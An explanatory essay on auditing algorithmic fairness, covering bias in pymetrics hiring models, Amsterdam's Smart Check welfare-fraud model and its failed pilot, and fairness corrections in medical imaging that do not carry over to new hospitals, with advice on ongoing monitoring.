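Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers typically rejected the rest.

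Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

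| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

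The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that had enough data to test. It is adjusted because some of several hundred tests will look significant by chance, and without the adjustment it would be 17.6%. The affected positions received a disproportionate share of Black applications, but this may be partly because a gap is easier to detect where many people apply.

### How pooling hides a gap

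Pooling averages positions that have a gap with positions that don't, as in this invented example:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Second | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.83 |

Pooling results across positions can hide a gap that exists in every position, if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a system recommends 40% of white and 30% of Black applicants for one position, and 80% and 60% for another. In both, the rate for Black applicants is 0.75 times the rate for white applicants. If 300 white and 100 Black people apply for the first position, and 100 white and 300 Black people apply for the second, the pooled rates are 50% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants.

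American guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, but New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to let auditors combine a vendor's data from several employers. A tool could then pass the city's audit while failing the rule at many of the employers that use it.

### Missing data on race

About 60% of the applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing values. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count every affected applicant or test positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race.

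Missing data also make gaps harder to detect in the positions that remain in the study. Suppose a system recommends 50% of 1,000 white applicants and 35% of 75 Black applicants for a position. The gap is statistically significant, at 2.5 times its standard error. If 60% of each group do not report their race, only 400 white and 30 Black applicants can be compared. The same gap is then 1.6 times its standard error, which is not significant, so the study would not count it.

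This reasoning supports a higher total, but not necessarily a higher percentage. If the people who reported their race played the games differently from those who didn't, the true gap in a position could be larger or smaller than the measured one. The positions without enough data may also have been fairer than the others.

### An audit that the models had passed

In the summer of 2020, pymetrics passed an audit that it paid for through a grant to Northeastern University. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that the auditors examined the code behind seven completed models and had the underlying data for one. Four pymetrics employees are among the paper's co-authors, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

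Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each protected group. The company searched for a combination of game results that predicted well and met the four-fifths rule. If it found no such combination, it released no model. The auditors confirmed that the code did this and that race and sex were not inputs. They also supplied deliberately skewed employee data to try to get a biased model past the checks, but failed.

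The audit and the later study are consistent, because the audit covered tests on past players and the study covered real applicants. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white and 42% of Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.84, which passes. If white applicants for a particular job do slightly better on the games and the model recommends 55% of them, but still 42% of Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.76, which fails. Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group might not resemble the applicants for a given job. The company said it rechecked models in use and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover those checks.

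Different applicants are only one possible explanation for the gaps. The company tested its models with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, while the study used a fixed score of 0.5, and a model can pass at one cut-off and fail at another. Some clients also had customised models. The study has no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so it can't show whether the games undervalued Black applicants or whether applicants for some positions differed in relevant skills. It also doesn't include uncorrected versions of the same models, so it can't rule out that the correction reduced much larger gaps without removing them.

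Relying on one vendor can also cause the same person to be rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, that figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent fictitious CVs to 108 large American companies. Employers sometimes shared a pymetrics model, and even different models used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. An applicant whom the games undervalued could therefore face the same disadvantage at several employers.

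### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam gave journalists unusual access to Smart Check, a model meant to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains the joint report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis.

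The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, yet more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

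Officials chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, not the false positive rate. The first model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not needing investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
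| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The last shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men.

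The city reweighted the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and a label that called for investigation. On the city's chosen measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially, as did an existing gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

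Encouraged by the improvement, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. In *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the model, the city stated at the time that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But in the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more applications for investigation and was barely better than caseworkers at finding those that needed it.

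The pilot's small size makes the reversal less certain. If half the applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15.0% of them and 12.3% of the men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference would be only about 1.6 times its standard error. The labels are also a problem, since the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective. A change in investigators' judgements could alter the measured bias even if the model's decisions stayed the same.

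Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled for investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the threshold could have reduced flags, but the reversal in bias was harder to explain. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, which makes the comparison before and after the correction less reliable.

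In November 2023, the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot, although some of the team had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found bias in their decisions. A committee representing benefit recipients had opposed the whole project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

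### Why a correction may not carry over

A change in the mix of applicants can undo a correction even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a developer uses past investigations to equalise Amsterdam's chosen measure across two groups. In group A, 40% of cases did not need investigation, and the model wrongly flags 30% of those. In group B, 60% did not need it, and the model wrongly flags 20% of those, so it wrongly flags 12% of each group overall. If 90% of new applications in both groups don't need investigation, the model will wrongly flag 27% of group A and 18% of group B at the same error rates.

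Separate thresholds for each group that equalise selection rates may also stop doing so when one group's scores change. Thresholds set for equal opportunity can still achieve it after base rates change, but only if the distribution of scores among suitable people in each group stays the same.

Retraining can also undo a correction if the developer reuses old settings. In the invented hiring file, reweighing gave each person hired from group B a weight of 1.6 because the company had hired only 25% of that group. Suppose the next file has the same number of applicants but a hiring rate of 40% in both groups. With the old weights, the weighted hiring rates would be 57% for B and 31% for A. The developer needs to recalculate the weights and test the new model, especially if the earlier model influenced who appears in the new data.

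Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, argue that the right remedy depends on how the data have changed, such as whether a hospital receives older patients, uses a different scanner or diagnoses the disease differently. They present statistical tests that help identify what has changed, but they found the real changes in two medical applications more complex than researchers often assume.

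### The same model at a new hospital

Medical imaging offers stronger evidence, because researchers can test one model on images from several places. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. They compared ordinary training against resampling and against four methods that change the training algorithm.

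On the Boston data, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrections closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. Models that were more accurate in Boston also tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic examined, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

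They also showed how to trace a new gap to the groups that caused it. A model trained at Stanford to identify X-rays with no sign of disease had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there. A false positive in this case is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. When the researchers tested it on the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men:

new gap = old gap + rise for women − rise for men = 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points

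The model had become worse for both sexes, but much more so for women. A hospital that saw only the 3.2-point gap would not know that men's results had also worsened.

On average across 42 comparisons, choosing an accurate model whose internal features revealed little about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps outside Boston than choosing the model with the smallest gap there. Adversarial training, which tries to remove that information, did best among the correction methods. This approach would be unsuitable where the characteristic affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer. Most of the methods tested correct the model during training, so the study provides only indirect evidence about reweighing and group thresholds.

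Later work has not found a correction that works reliably in new settings. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that no model can perform perfectly in every setting, and that every correction relies on assumptions about what caused the bias. *FairGen* (2026) used three outside collections to test a method that generates artificial medical images. The method's accuracy remained competitive, but it did better on some fairness measures than on others.

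Many developers do not run such tests. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a model at a hospital that had not supplied training data, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven checked for differences between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None had shown that a correction worked in a test planned in advance and run on new patients.

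### What continuing checks must measure

An organisation needs to measure selection rates among its own applicants, separately for each job or site, and report how many people each rate is based on. It should also track who applies, how their features are changing and how many applicants have no group recorded. Otherwise, a change in the applicants could be mistaken for a change in the model.

Error rates are harder to monitor because they require true outcomes, including for people the model did not select. Suppose a city's welfare model flags 200 of 1,600 applications for errors. Investigating only those 200 would show how often the flags were wrong, but not how many applications with errors the model had missed. If the city also checked a random 200 of the other 1,400 and found errors in 10, it could estimate that the model had missed about 70. It would need a larger sample to compare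 groups reliably. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that a hospital adopting a model needs a new audit if its patients differ from those at the previous hospital, but often has no expert labels for them.

The checks should include groups that the correction did not target, such as parents in Amsterdam, and combinations of characteristics. When Bommasani and colleagues compared groups by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. It also helps to keep measuring the process that the model replaces, so that the two can be compared. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam could no longer compare its model with caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had taken over their screening.

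Fairness drift means that a model's performance changes by different amounts in different groups. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks when such a change should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Frequent checks on many groups will produce some false alarms, but waiting for certainty leaves people exposed to a faulty model. One compromise is to add up small excesses over an agreed limit and act when the total gets too high, though Narla has tested this only on simulated changes. Before the model goes into use, the organisation has to choose the limit and the person who can switch the model off. None of the 78 ultrasound studies had set a fairness limit in advance.
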